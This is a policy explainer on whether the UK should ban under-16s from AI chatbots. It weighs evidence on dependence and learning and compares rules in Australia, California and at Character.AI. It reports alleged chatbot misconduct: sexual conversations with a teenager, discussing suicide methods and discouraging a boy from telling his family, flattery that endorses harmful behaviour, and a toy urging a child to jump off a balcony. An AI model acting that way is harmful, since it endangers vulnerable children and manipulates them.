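In February, Liz Kendall was worried about children forming relationships with chatbots, and testing single answers reveals little about that risk. A companion that never gives a harmful answer might still leave a child less willing to deal with other people. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, discusses risks like this that build up over many conversations. When the government announced what the consultation would cover, it cited emerging research on emotionally dependent relationships but said that the effects "are not fully known", LBC reported.

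Many children feel some attachment to chatbots. In the Internet Matters survey, a third of child users, and half of the vulnerable ones, said that talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend. That could be the beginning of dependence, or the children could simply be describing software that chats in a friendly way. A single survey cannot show which. Lonely children may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make children lonelier, or both may happen. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same children for months and see whether those who used chatbots more went on to spend less time with friends.

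In the best-known experiment on the question, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks (Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence and less socialising. But the participants chose how long to spend on it, so the link with time does not prove that the chatbot caused the loneliness. The study also tested a general assistant rather than a companion chatbot.

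*Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report by the British think tank Autonomy, found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had interacted with an AI companion and that about half of those were regular users. Two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support, and one in ten reported intimate or sexual interactions. Only a quarter trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit". These figures don't cover under-16s, but they give some idea of what younger teenagers may do in a few years if companions remain as easy to get.

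The American survey gives some reason to doubt that most children are becoming hooked. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 enjoyed AI "a lot", and AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen media surveyed. When the researchers asked young people which one platform they could not live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of the younger group chose YouTube. The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that children may treat AI as a tool, like a search engine. Those who used AI on the day before the survey spent about an hour on it, whether they were 10 or 16. But a small number of children could be in serious difficulty without it showing in these overall figures.

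### Mental health advice and the lawsuits

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, as had 22% of those aged 18 to 21. Of those who had asked, 93% found the advice at least somewhat helpful.

That is weak evidence of benefit, because the researchers did not see the advice or check whether the young people got better. A chatbot that agrees with everything an anxious 15-year-old believes may feel helpful while making the anxiety worse. On the other hand, adults who pose as teenagers in tests choose the conversations most likely to go wrong, so they learn little about teenagers who, for example, ask how to calm down before an exam and get a sensible answer.

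Much of the public alarm comes from the deaths of individual teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its characters, that the character had engaged in sexual conversations with him, and that the company had failed to protect him when he talked about suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, without deciding whether the claims were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, which left the allegations unproven.

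In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The first case concerns a companion chatbot and the second a general assistant, so a rule covering only companions would not have applied to the second. A ban on under-16s would not have covered Adam Raine either, because he was 16. If the allegations are true, they show how badly a chatbot can fail a child in crisis. Lawsuits can't establish how often this happens, or how many children in crisis chatbots have steered towards help, because a child who gets help has no reason to sue.

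### Learning

The evidence of benefit is strongest for schoolwork, where researchers have run randomised trials. They choose at random which pupils use a chatbot, so a difference in results is likely to come from the chatbot.

Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), tested nearly 1,000 high school maths pupils in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, a second used a version designed to give hints without revealing the answer, and a third had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In a later exam taken without any help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the group without a chatbot.

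Many of the pupils with the ordinary chatbot had apparently let it do the work for them. The tutoring version avoided most of that harm, but pupils who used it did no better at mathematics than their classmates when working alone. The trial supports limits on how homework chatbots behave more clearly than it supports giving them to children. It also makes the Survation figure on homework hard to interpret, because the 51% would include both teenagers who ask for an explanation and those who copy out an essay.

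A trial in Nigeria had better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used Microsoft's Copilot with teachers on hand. On a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, pupils who won a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who did not, a large effect for six weeks. However, the pupils who missed out received no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time. Both trials used general assistants from an earlier generation, and neither shows what happens when a child talks to a chatbot alone at home.

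### Children with nobody else to ask

Some children may ask a chatbot questions they would not ask a parent or teacher. One in eight children in the Internet Matters survey said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, and the share was higher among vulnerable children. If a boy is being bullied and has told no one, even an ordinary reply advising him to speak to a teacher could help. But he might also decide that telling the chatbot is enough, and not tell anyone else.

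The survey does not show which of these happens more often. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar children with and without access to a chatbot, and check later whether they had spoken to an adult. The nearest evidence comes from children's own accounts. Some told Internet Matters that they had used a chatbot to practise a conversation they wanted to have with a friend. For them, the chatbot was a step towards talking to somebody. Developers who design a companion to keep a child talking to it would have less reason to make it encourage that step.

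## Should under-16s be banned outright, or should content be controlled?

The evidence so far does not justify banning under-16s from every AI chatbot, but controlling content alone would leave a serious gap. Content controls deal with dangerous answers, but a child can still become attached to a chatbot that never gives one. Bans on companion chatbots and limits on how chatbots behave towards children address attachment more directly, though there is little evidence yet on how well they work. An outright ban would cover both dangerous answers and attachment, but it would also take a study aid away from under-16s and make adults show that they are adults. Australia, California and the company Character.AI have all stopped short of an outright ban, and all set their main age limit at 18 rather than 16.

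### Five options

A government can choose among five kinds of rule, or combine them. They run here from strictest to mildest.

| Option | What the provider must do | Must it know the user's age? |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Turn away everyone under 16 | Yes, for every user |
| Ban on one category, such as companion chatbots | Turn children away from that kind of product only | Yes, for every user of that product |
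| Feature limits | Switch off or restrict features for children, such as memory, romantic role-play or long sessions | Only if adults are to keep those features |
| Content controls | Stop the chatbot giving children certain kinds of answer | Only if adults are to keep getting those answers |
| Parental consent | Get a parent's agreement before a child uses the chatbot | Yes, and it must also know who the parent is |

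Under either kind of ban, a provider has to tell a 15-year-old from a 25-year-old. With feature limits or content controls, it can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the children's version. Australia allows this. According to its regulator, eSafety, companion chatbot providers can either check users' ages before the chatbot produces sexually explicit material or prevent it from producing any.

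A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 gives chatbot operators a similar choice (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). They must either determine their users' ages or give all users the protections meant for children. Few companies are likely to choose the second option, because adults would lose the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and be limited to two hours a day unless the company actually knew they were adults.

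In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a category ban, S 9051, which would keep companion chatbots from under-18s. The vote was 137 to 0 in the Assembly and 60 to 0 in the Senate, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Companies could face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill would also stop chatbots from encouraging children to keep conversations secret, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. California has a much narrower category ban, a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for under-16s, CalMatters reported in September.

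A category ban can also be conditional. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because, according to DLA Piper (2025), its prohibitions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots. The bill's sponsor, the campaign group Common Sense Media, blamed industry lobbying. Its *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) described the bill as requiring companies to meet basic safety standards before offering companions to minors.

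Content controls could amount to a ban, depending on what the law requires. Developers cannot guarantee that a language model will never give a certain kind of answer, so a rule that requires a guarantee works as a ban. A rule that requires "reasonable measures", the phrase in California's new law, lets companies keep serving children despite some mistakes.

Parental consent leaves the decision to families. A bill in the US Congress, the CHATBOT Act, would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls the bill flawed but approves of its emphasis on parents. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that good parental controls suit families' differences better than a single rule. But the Electronic Frontier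 Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the bill, which Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers access AI.

California's new law requires operators to let parents switch off access for a child under 16, though it does not require parental consent. In effect, each family can decide whether to block access, a question Starmer's government put to the whole country.

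### One 14-year-old under each rule

Suppose a 14-year-old uses a general assistant such as ChatGPT for her history homework. One evening she tells it that she has been hurting herself and asks how to keep her parents from finding out.

If an outright ban works, a girl under 16 has no assistant to confide in or to help with her history work. She might talk to a friend or a teacher, type her question into a search engine, or tell nobody. If she gets past the ban with a false age, the assistant will treat her as an adult, and any protections for children will be off. The company may have built few of them. In California, most of the new child-safety duties apply only to operators that allow children to use their services, although every operator must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm.

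A ban on companion chatbots would not affect her unless the law defined them broadly enough to include her homework assistant. Feature limits would not determine how the assistant answers her question, but if they turned off its memory, it might not connect what she says tonight with what she says next week. California's law reduces this risk by letting a chatbot use earlier information it needs to keep a child safe.

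Content controls most directly affect how a chatbot replies to a girl who tells it about self-harm. A crude filter that refused to discuss the subject at all would keep harmful advice from her, but it would also end what may be the first conversation in which she has told anyone. A better rule also specifies what the chatbot must do. Under California's law, the operator must refer her clearly to a crisis service and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot discouraging her from telling a suitable adult. If the operator decides that she is in imminent danger, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to hers, when that is safe, or give her a direct route to a helpline. If the operator knows that she has already seriously harmed herself, it must tell a parent where practicable.

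That last duty might save her life, but it is also what she feared. The law requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. Some children will read the warning and say nothing, or use another chatbot.

Under a parental consent rule, a girl's parents might agree in September to let her use an AI assistant for homework. That consent gives the assistant no guidance on how to answer her in November. It would help only if combined with another measure, such as a linked account or a rule on how the assistant should answer.

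### The case for an outright ban

Many campaigners who want to keep children away from chatbots mean companion chatbots. The Welsh Government's online safety guide on Hwb, its education site, cites Common Sense Media research that concluded nobody under 18 should use them. England's Children's Commissioner, Dame Rachel de Souza, welcomed Starmer's February plans for "tackling the use of AI chatbots", but the only ban she mentioned was the possible social media ban.

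One argument for banning the other chatbots too is that everyone would understand the rule. "Not before 16" is easy for a parent to remember and a school to repeat. Rules that control content can be very long. California's law lists 14 things that operators must try to stop a chatbot doing with a child, including giving praise "disproportionate to the context", a phrase that a company and a court could easily interpret differently.

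In eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, Australian commissioner Inman Grant said that society does not let children walk into bars or casinos, yet they have had no such safeguards online. But the codes she was introducing restrict certain material and still let children use chatbots. A casino can also check ages at the door, whereas a child may come across a chatbot inside a search engine or a phone. An age limit of 16 would be much clearer about age than about which products it covered. There is also no evidence here that families would follow a simple limit more closely than a set of controls.

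The argument that content filters fail has more evidence behind it. In tests, researchers posing as 13-year-olds got harmful answers from ChatGPT, and mainstream chatbots became more likely to give harmful responses as conversations went on. Australia's regulator, eSafety, questioned four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It said all but Character.AI failed to direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in users' messages. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff or moderators.

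Those last findings are mostly about companies that had not built safeguards, and a legal duty could make them do so. The case of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, is more troubling because ChatGPT did have safeguards. Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026), which promoted the California law named after Adam, says the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. That count does not separate harmful replies from appeals to seek help, and OpenAI says ChatGPT made more than 100 such appeals. If the count is right, though, the company had many chances to step in.

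A ban relies on age checks, which can fail, as content filters can, so the failure of filters does not settle the case for a ban. A failed filter exposes a child to one or more bad answers, while a failed age check gives her the adult version of the whole service. A government that wanted to protect children from both kinds of failure would need content controls for everyone, with or without a ban.

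Emotional attachment is the best argument against relying on content controls, because a filter would not block a chatbot's affectionate messages. The Department for Education has already tried to deal with this in England's schools through product standards. *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, describes these standards, under which developers should not cultivate personal relationships with users and should avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand".

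Commercial pressure may make the problem worse. *SB 1119* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. Users trusted the flattering AI more and wanted to use it again, so a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to leave the flattery in. It is unknown how strongly this affects children.

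The obvious response is to limit particular chatbot features. California's law requires operators to take reasonable measures against simulated romance, claims of a special understanding of the child and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Ambrose thinks such rules go too far. He advises lawmakers against setting time limits and scapegoating sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, and he rejects the idea that children are addicted. The evidence on dependence in children is thin, so strong claims on either side warrant caution.

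Attachment is a stronger reason to ban companion chatbots than to ban homework assistants. It would justify an outright ban only if companies could not, or would not, stop general assistants from behaving like companions. Inman Grant has warned that the capabilities of companions and general assistants are starting to converge. If that continues despite feature limits, the case for an outright ban will strengthen.

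### The case against an outright ban

The argument against a ban with the best evidence is that children would lose help with learning. Ofcom found that 43% of children online use chatbots for schoolwork, and randomised trials have shown that the effect on learning depends on how the chatbot is designed. A ban would remove chatbots that explain a sum as well as those that simply do it. It could exempt tools that schools choose and supervise, and the Department for Education's standards already describe what such tools should be like. That would preserve much of the benefit, but not for children whose school had no such tool or let pupils use it only in lessons.

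Children might also move to less safe services, and there is some sign of this happening. According to CMS, after Character.AI announced that it would shut out under-18s, smaller developers set up services to attract the displaced teenagers and advertised them on social media. CMS describes these services as quick to build, cheap to run and generally far less safe. It gives no figures for how many teenagers moved, so the size of the market is unclear.

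Character.AI acted alone, however, and a law would bind its competitors too. Regulators can also put pressure on the companies that lead children to small apps. The Star's *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) reports that the regulator said it might act against "gatekeeper" services before Australia's codes took effect. Delisting an app would not remove it from the web, though. Strict feature limits could also drive children away, since a child who loses a romantic chatbot may look for another. An outright ban would give many more children, including those who only want help with subjects such as chemistry, a reason to look elsewhere.

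An outright ban would affect adults too, because providers would have to establish that each adult user was old enough. Around two-thirds of adults in Great Britain have recently used a chatbot. Companies opposing the New York bill argued that checking ages can mean collecting more personal data, according to Tech Times. This objection is especially strong for chatbots, because people may tell them things they would not want attached to their names.

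There are less intrusive ways to check age. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) explains that Australia's codes do not require government identity documents. California's law tells operators to start with an age bracket supplied by the user's operating system or app store. Ambrose would go further and have parents mark a child's device with a "child flag" that apps and websites could detect, so that adult users would not have to do anything. But the flag would identify only children whose parents chose to set it, so it could support parental controls but would be a weak basis for a ban meant to cover every child.

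Defining a chatbot may be the hardest problem. Search engines now write answers, phones have assistants that hold a conversation, and a maths app may include a tutor that chats. If a ban covered only products sold as chatbots, children could get much the same thing from a search engine, but a ban on every product that can converse could cut them off from ordinary search and homework tools.

Lawmakers who target only companion chatbots have had difficulty separating them from general assistants. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* counts any chatbot that people can use for companionship or emotional support, including general assistants. California's definition covers systems that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, video game characters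 and standalone voice-activated devices, but ChatGPT appears to fit. In New York, companies warned that a broad definition could include homework helpers, while supporters replied that the bill was about companion design.

CMS reports criticism that a narrow definition, covering only chatbots whose main purpose is sexual or romantic, would miss general companion apps, where a child can become dependent on the chatbot or create a romantic character.

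Every option in the table needs a definition, but a broad definition is much safer for content controls than for a ban. If lawmakers accidentally include a search engine in a rule about self-harm, it has to show a helpline, whereas the same mistake in an outright ban would stop a 15-year-old from using it for her coursework.

### Australia, California and Character.AI

These three cases combine the options in different ways, and none closes every chatbot to children.

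| | Character.AI | Australia's codes | California's new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the rule | The company | Industry drafted it and the regulator enforces it | The state legislature |
| Starting date | 25 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 for companion chatbots | 1 July 2027 for the main duties |
| What under-18s lose | Open-ended chat with characters | Sexually explicit, very violent and self-harm material | By default, memory, notifications and more than two hours a day |
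| What they keep | Other features, such as "Stories" | Other uses of chatbots | Use of chatbots within the limits, unless the operator excludes children or a parent switches off access for an under-16 |
| Results so far | Teenagers lost the feature, and rivals sought their custom | Some companies improved or left, but other pressures were at work | None yet |

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would ban teenagers from talking to its chatbots, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, Fortune). In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, the company referred to questions about "how teens do, and should, interact with this new technology". Teenagers could still chat under other restrictions until the ban took full effect.

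Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's age limit, but there were doubts about how the company would identify teenagers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The doubts were reasonable, since Hwb's guide warned while the company was still preparing the change that users entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one. Character.AI added age assurance for Australian users in early 2026, after the regulator questioned the company.

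The decision shows that a company can remove its central feature for children and keep a separate product for them, but not whether those children are better off. Some may have spent more time with friends, and others may have gone to one of the new apps.

In Australia, a companion chatbot that can generate restricted material must confirm that a user is 18 or over before providing it, either at login or when the user asks for the material. Companies that ignore a direction to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The regulator made chatbots one of its first enforcement priorities for 2026.

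Three of the four companion services that eSafety had questioned soon made changes. Character.AI removed chat for under-18s, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Chai made users pay to chat, which might put off children without a bank card but is not an age check. The fourth, Nomi, promised to do more on age assurance. eSafety called these developments positive. They cannot be credited entirely to the codes, because eSafety had sent its questions in October 2025, five months before the codes applied to companion chatbots, and Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States.

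The regulator's own survey suggests that a rule limited to companions would not affect most young people who use AI chatbots. Of the 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 surveyed, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Australia's codes also cover general assistants that can produce restricted material without proper safeguards. They do not cover chatbots that follow the content rules but make children dependent on them.

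In October the Australian government accepted an amendment to its digital duty of care bill covering chatbots that feign emotional closeness and also lead a child to rely on them "in place of human relationships", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). A chatbot has to do both, so a kind tone alone would not be enough. The amendment does not stop children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global annual revenue, as reported in Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Australia, which led the way in banning under-16s from social media accounts, has chosen to regulate how chatbots behave rather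 than ban under-16s from using them.

California reached a similar position in two stages. Its first law, SB 243 of 2025, made operators remind children every three hours that they were talking to a machine and should take a break. But these safeguards applied only when an operator knew that the user was a minor, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out, so a company that avoided finding out had fewer obligations.

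The 2026 law removes that advantage by making operators either determine users' ages or protect everyone. It replaces the three-hourly reminder with default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. OpenAI supported the law, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version as too prescriptive and burdensome, while some of the bill's supporters wanted it to be stronger.

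The change may leave a gap of six months between the end of the old reminders and the start of the new limits. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy, and the gap will arise if the repeal of the reminders does too. Operators will also have to undergo independent compliance audits, but the attorney general may ask for a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore learn little from the audits about whether the limits work.

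## What did the government decide about chatbots?

The government decided to let children keep using AI chatbots, with limits until they turn 18. In June 2026 it promised to keep under-18s off chatbots that mainly offer sexual role-play, and to block sexual features for them on other chatbots. In July it added compulsory breaks. None of these limits is law yet. The first regulations, which ministers announced on 7 December, cover social media accounts, with chatbots to follow later.

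### June: an age limit for sexual chatbots

On 15 June, Starmer (2026) said in *PM remarks from Downing Street on social media* that "a full ban is the right choice" for under-16s on social media, but his government did not ban them from all chatbots. The UK government said in a progress statement that day that it would close chatbots to under-18s if their "primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships". General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT "will not be age gated", but users will have to prove they are over 18 to use features that allow sexually explicit interaction.

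Ministers left general chatbots open to children because they accepted that children benefit from them. One 15-year-old with dyslexia had told the National Youth Agency that she would struggle without hers. Another asked AI to explain maths questions that a teacher had not explained properly. The case for the limits on sexual content came partly from campaigners' tests and partly from accounts like one that the NSPCC submitted from its helpline, Childline, in which a 13-year-old girl described the characters in an app becoming "quite sexual". She had seen more explicit things online, but role-play felt more real to her. The government called the evidence on whether chatbots affect children's development and critical thinking "currently inconclusive".

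The scope of the age limit is unclear. Ministers called the banned products "romantic companion" chatbots in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), but defined them as "designed to simulate sexual relationships or roleplay with users". A chatbot character that tells a 14-year-old every night that he loves her, but never says anything sexual, would fit the label but might not meet the definition. CMS reported that critics of a narrow definition were worried about this gap.

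General-purpose chatbots raise a similar problem. In her foreword to the progress statement, Kendall promised to keep children from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction", but the chapter on chatbots covers any feature that enables it. If a determined 15-year-old gets a chatbot with no adult mode to produce sexual role-play, its developer has arguably broken the rule in the chapter but not the narrower one in the foreword. That could easily happen, since the government cited evidence of grooming-like behaviour by general-purpose services.

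Kendall told MPs in *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media* that Britain was the first country to bar under-18s from sexualised chatbots. This was somewhat overstated, because Britain had only announced a plan, and since March Australia had required companion chatbots to confirm that users were adults before producing sexually explicit material. The British rule would be stricter in one way, because it would bar children from the whole service, not only its explicit content.

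Researchers in the University of Oxford's Department of Psychiatry welcomed the focus on children's safety, but argued that the design of AI systems matters more than who can use them. In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues also welcomed ministers' recognition of distinct risks to young people, but added that the young have "bigger worries about AI". Kendall had left some of the harder questions open, telling MPs that therapy apps raised serious concerns but might have benefits, and that she would return in July with wider measures.

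### What people told the consultation

The government published its findings on chatbots in both June and July. They come from different groups, which are easy to confuse.

| View | Who held it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that mimic friendship carry particular risks | Respondents to the full consultation | 80% |
| Chatbots that mimic friendship carry particular risks | Respondents aged 16 to 21 | 68% |
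| Chatbots that encourage longer conversations need restrictions | Respondents aged 16 to 21 | 59% |
| Chatbots should have limits on their features | Respondents to the parents' consultation | 95% |
| Chatbots should have limits on their features | Respondents aged 16 to 21 | 74% |
| Chatbots should have a minimum age | Parents | Over 90% |
| Chatbots should have a minimum age | "Children" | 66% |
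| Young people see chatbots as a source of emotional or mental health support | Respondents aged 16 to 21 | 18% |

The UK government opened the consultation to everyone, with a full survey, one for parents and one for children. Respondents chose to take part, and people who worry about chatbots had more reason to do so than people who never think about them, so these percentages do not measure what the country believes. Nine in ten parents who answered the consultation wanted a social media ban, according to Kendall, compared with three-quarters of people in the government's large representative survey. Support for limits on chatbots may be inflated in the same way. However, the often-quoted total of 116,211 people includes some who took part in representative polls.

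The young people in the table are also older than those Starmer had asked about. Most of the figures cover respondents aged 16 to 21, who would not have been affected by an outright ban on under-16s. The government attributed the 66% to "children", but it used the same word for the 74%, which elsewhere it gave as the share of 16- to 21-year-olds, so the 66% may also describe that age group.

Most respondents wanted a minimum age for chatbots, but the government did not set one for all chatbots. The survey question offered no ages to choose from, so the result cannot show how many people wanted a ban up to 16. It also does not support having no limit. Respondents also saw real benefits in chatbots, and parents and young people ranked help with finding information and learning highest.

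### July: compulsory breaks, and bans in reserve

In its full response, published on 15 July, the UK government promised to require chatbots to have regular breaks for everyone under 18. It wanted to discourage very long sessions and the emotional attachment some children may develop. An expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner will advise ministers on how long the breaks should last and how often they should happen. That suggests a real pause rather than just a message a child can dismiss.

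Breaks address the concern of the 59% of young respondents who wanted restrictions on chatbots that keep conversations going. They do much less about chatbots imitating friendship, which worried more people. A chatbot could obey the rule and still tell a lonely child after every break how much it had missed her. Britain has so far promised only to interrupt such talk with breaks, whereas California will require companies to take reasonable measures against it.

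Whether most children notice the breaks will depend on how far apart they are. In the American survey described earlier, children who had used AI the day before spent about an hour on it. A break every two hours would not affect a typical child, though it might reach the few who talk to a companion all evening. A break every 20 minutes would also interrupt a child revising chemistry.

The government had better evidence for its limits on social media than for its breaks from chatbots. It ran four-week pilots in which around 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17 either had no new limit or tried one of three: 15 minutes a day on each app, no social media apps, or a curfew from 9pm to 7am. Families found the curfew the most workable, and ministers then chose a default curfew from midnight to 6am for 16- and 17-year-olds. Ministers cited no comparable trial of breaks from chatbots. A 17-year-old will be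 able to switch off the curfew on Instagram but, as the plan stands, not the breaks on ChatGPT.

The government promised action on mental health without deciding what it would be. It said it would work with regulators on chatbots that give children harmful, inaccurate or unverified advice, and would consider "a full range of options", including banning particular services if other safeguards prove insufficient. The government described the possible targets as "chatbots that pose a serious threat to children", according to Pinsent Masons.

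The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can already act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. This power would cover a therapy app that advertises a cure for anxiety, but it may not cover a general assistant, such as the chatbot in the Adam Raine lawsuit, if the assistant answers a 14-year-old's questions about panic attacks without making medical claims.

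The July response did little to extend content controls, the alternative to a ban that politicians had talked about most in February. Ministers pointed out the Online Safety Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most. For the other chatbots, they repeated the February promise about illegal content. This still leaves legal but harmful answers from those chatbots unregulated, unless the action on mental health advice covers them.

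Ministers also left the age for consenting to data use at 13, so parents gained no new right of consent. In the full consultation, 54% of respondents favoured raising it to 16 and 12% favoured keeping it at 13. The government said it would first see how the social media ban worked. For now it offered parents advice, including material on chatbots for its Kids Online Safety Hub.

Chatbots "typically used in business or customer service settings" will be exempt, so someone asking a railway company's chatbot for a refund won't face a compulsory break. But some products are hard to classify. Microsoft's Copilot is an office tool, and it was also the tutor in the Nigerian school trial. The government left the definitions to the regulations. The day after the response appeared, Figueiredo (2026) noted in *Latest UK social media safety package leaves plenty of questions unanswered* that it was still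 unclear which services the package covered and how it would fit with Ofcom's existing rules.

The UK government ruled out banning children from general-purpose chatbots in its June progress statement. In its July response, it left open whether to ban them from services that give dangerous mental health advice. Ministers seem to have expected confusion about a ban, as the government added the question "Do these measures mean children will be banned from using AI chatbots?" to its public fact sheet on 17 July.

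### A new prime minister and a new department

The people who made these decisions soon lost responsibility for carrying them out. A week after the June announcement, Starmer said he would resign, and Andy Burnham succeeded him as prime minister. Online safety moved from Kendall's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to a department led by Lisa Nandy. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the official record of the debate on 8 September, lists her as Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (2026), delivered that day, updated MPs on the government's next steps.

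The new government kept the chatbot plans when it took over. Nandy's department published a version of the fact sheet, dated 18 September, that still included the questions on the harms of chatbots, a possible ban and mandatory breaks. On 30 September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules* that Nandy had said there was "really a problem" with Ofcom's ability to enforce the existing rules and had signalled further regulation. Rules on chatbots would add to Ofcom's work.

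Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, reported that by late November 52 MPs and peers wanted shops to stop selling AI chatbot toys until the makers had proved them safe. One toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. The summer's decisions had barely covered such toys. Whether they count as chatbots under the planned rules will depend on definitions that ministers have yet to publish.

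### December: regulations without chatbots

Late on 7 December the government announced its first regulations on children's access, and said it would lay them before Parliament the next day. From 26 May 2027, social media platforms must keep under-16s out using highly effective age assurance. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) lists YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest as services the rule is expected to cover. Ofcom will publish the final list in May. Both Houses must approve the regulations before they become law.

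The rule applies to a platform where users can see other users' content if it also has an infinite feed, or if it combines persuasive features, such as likes or disappearing stories, with prominent ways to interact with other people. Self (2026) explained in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* that a platform would escape the ban if it removed the features that trigger it. Companies that break the rule face the same maximum fines as for other breaches of the Online Safety Act.

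An ordinary chatbot does not meet that test. A child who asks ChatGPT about the Tudors sees no other user's posts, so she can keep using it. The ban will affect some chatbots indirectly. A 14-year-old who loses his X account because of the site's feed also loses access to Grok through that account. A companion site where users publish characters and browse other people's could meet the test, depending on its design.

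The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport also listed the regulations it would bring forward by May 2027, which cover livestreaming, contact with strangers, curfews and autoplay for 16- and 17-year-olds, and platforms that offer infinite feeds to people without accounts. None of the listed measures is about chatbots. The rule on strangers will not apply to them either, because the government's June definition refers to "unknown users" who contact children, and a chatbot is not a user.

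Opposition parties complained about other gaps. Laura Trott, the Conservative shadow education secretary, said that naming platforms was not enough and that ministers must tackle addictive design. Anna Sabine, the Liberal Democrat culture spokesperson, warned that children would move to smaller and possibly more harmful platforms, according to Self. Some children might also spend more time with chatbots, which they will still be able to use.

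The chatbot measures still have a political deadline. In July Kendall promised further regulations within a year, which means by mid-July 2027. The social media rules appear to meet the legal duty to produce a first set of regulations, so if the Burnham government did not act on chatbots by that deadline, it would break its predecessor's promise but probably not the law.

The table shows where each measure stood on 8 December 2026, with the social media ban for comparison.

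| Measure | Age covered | Legal status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on illegal and harmful content for chatbots already under the Online Safety Act | All ages for illegal content, under-18s for harmful content | In force | March and July 2025 |
| Duties on illegal content for all other chatbots | All ages | Ministers have the power but have announced no regulations | Promised February 2026, power since 29 April 2026 |
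| No access to chatbots whose main purpose is sexual | Under 18 | Policy only | Announced 15 June 2026, no start date |
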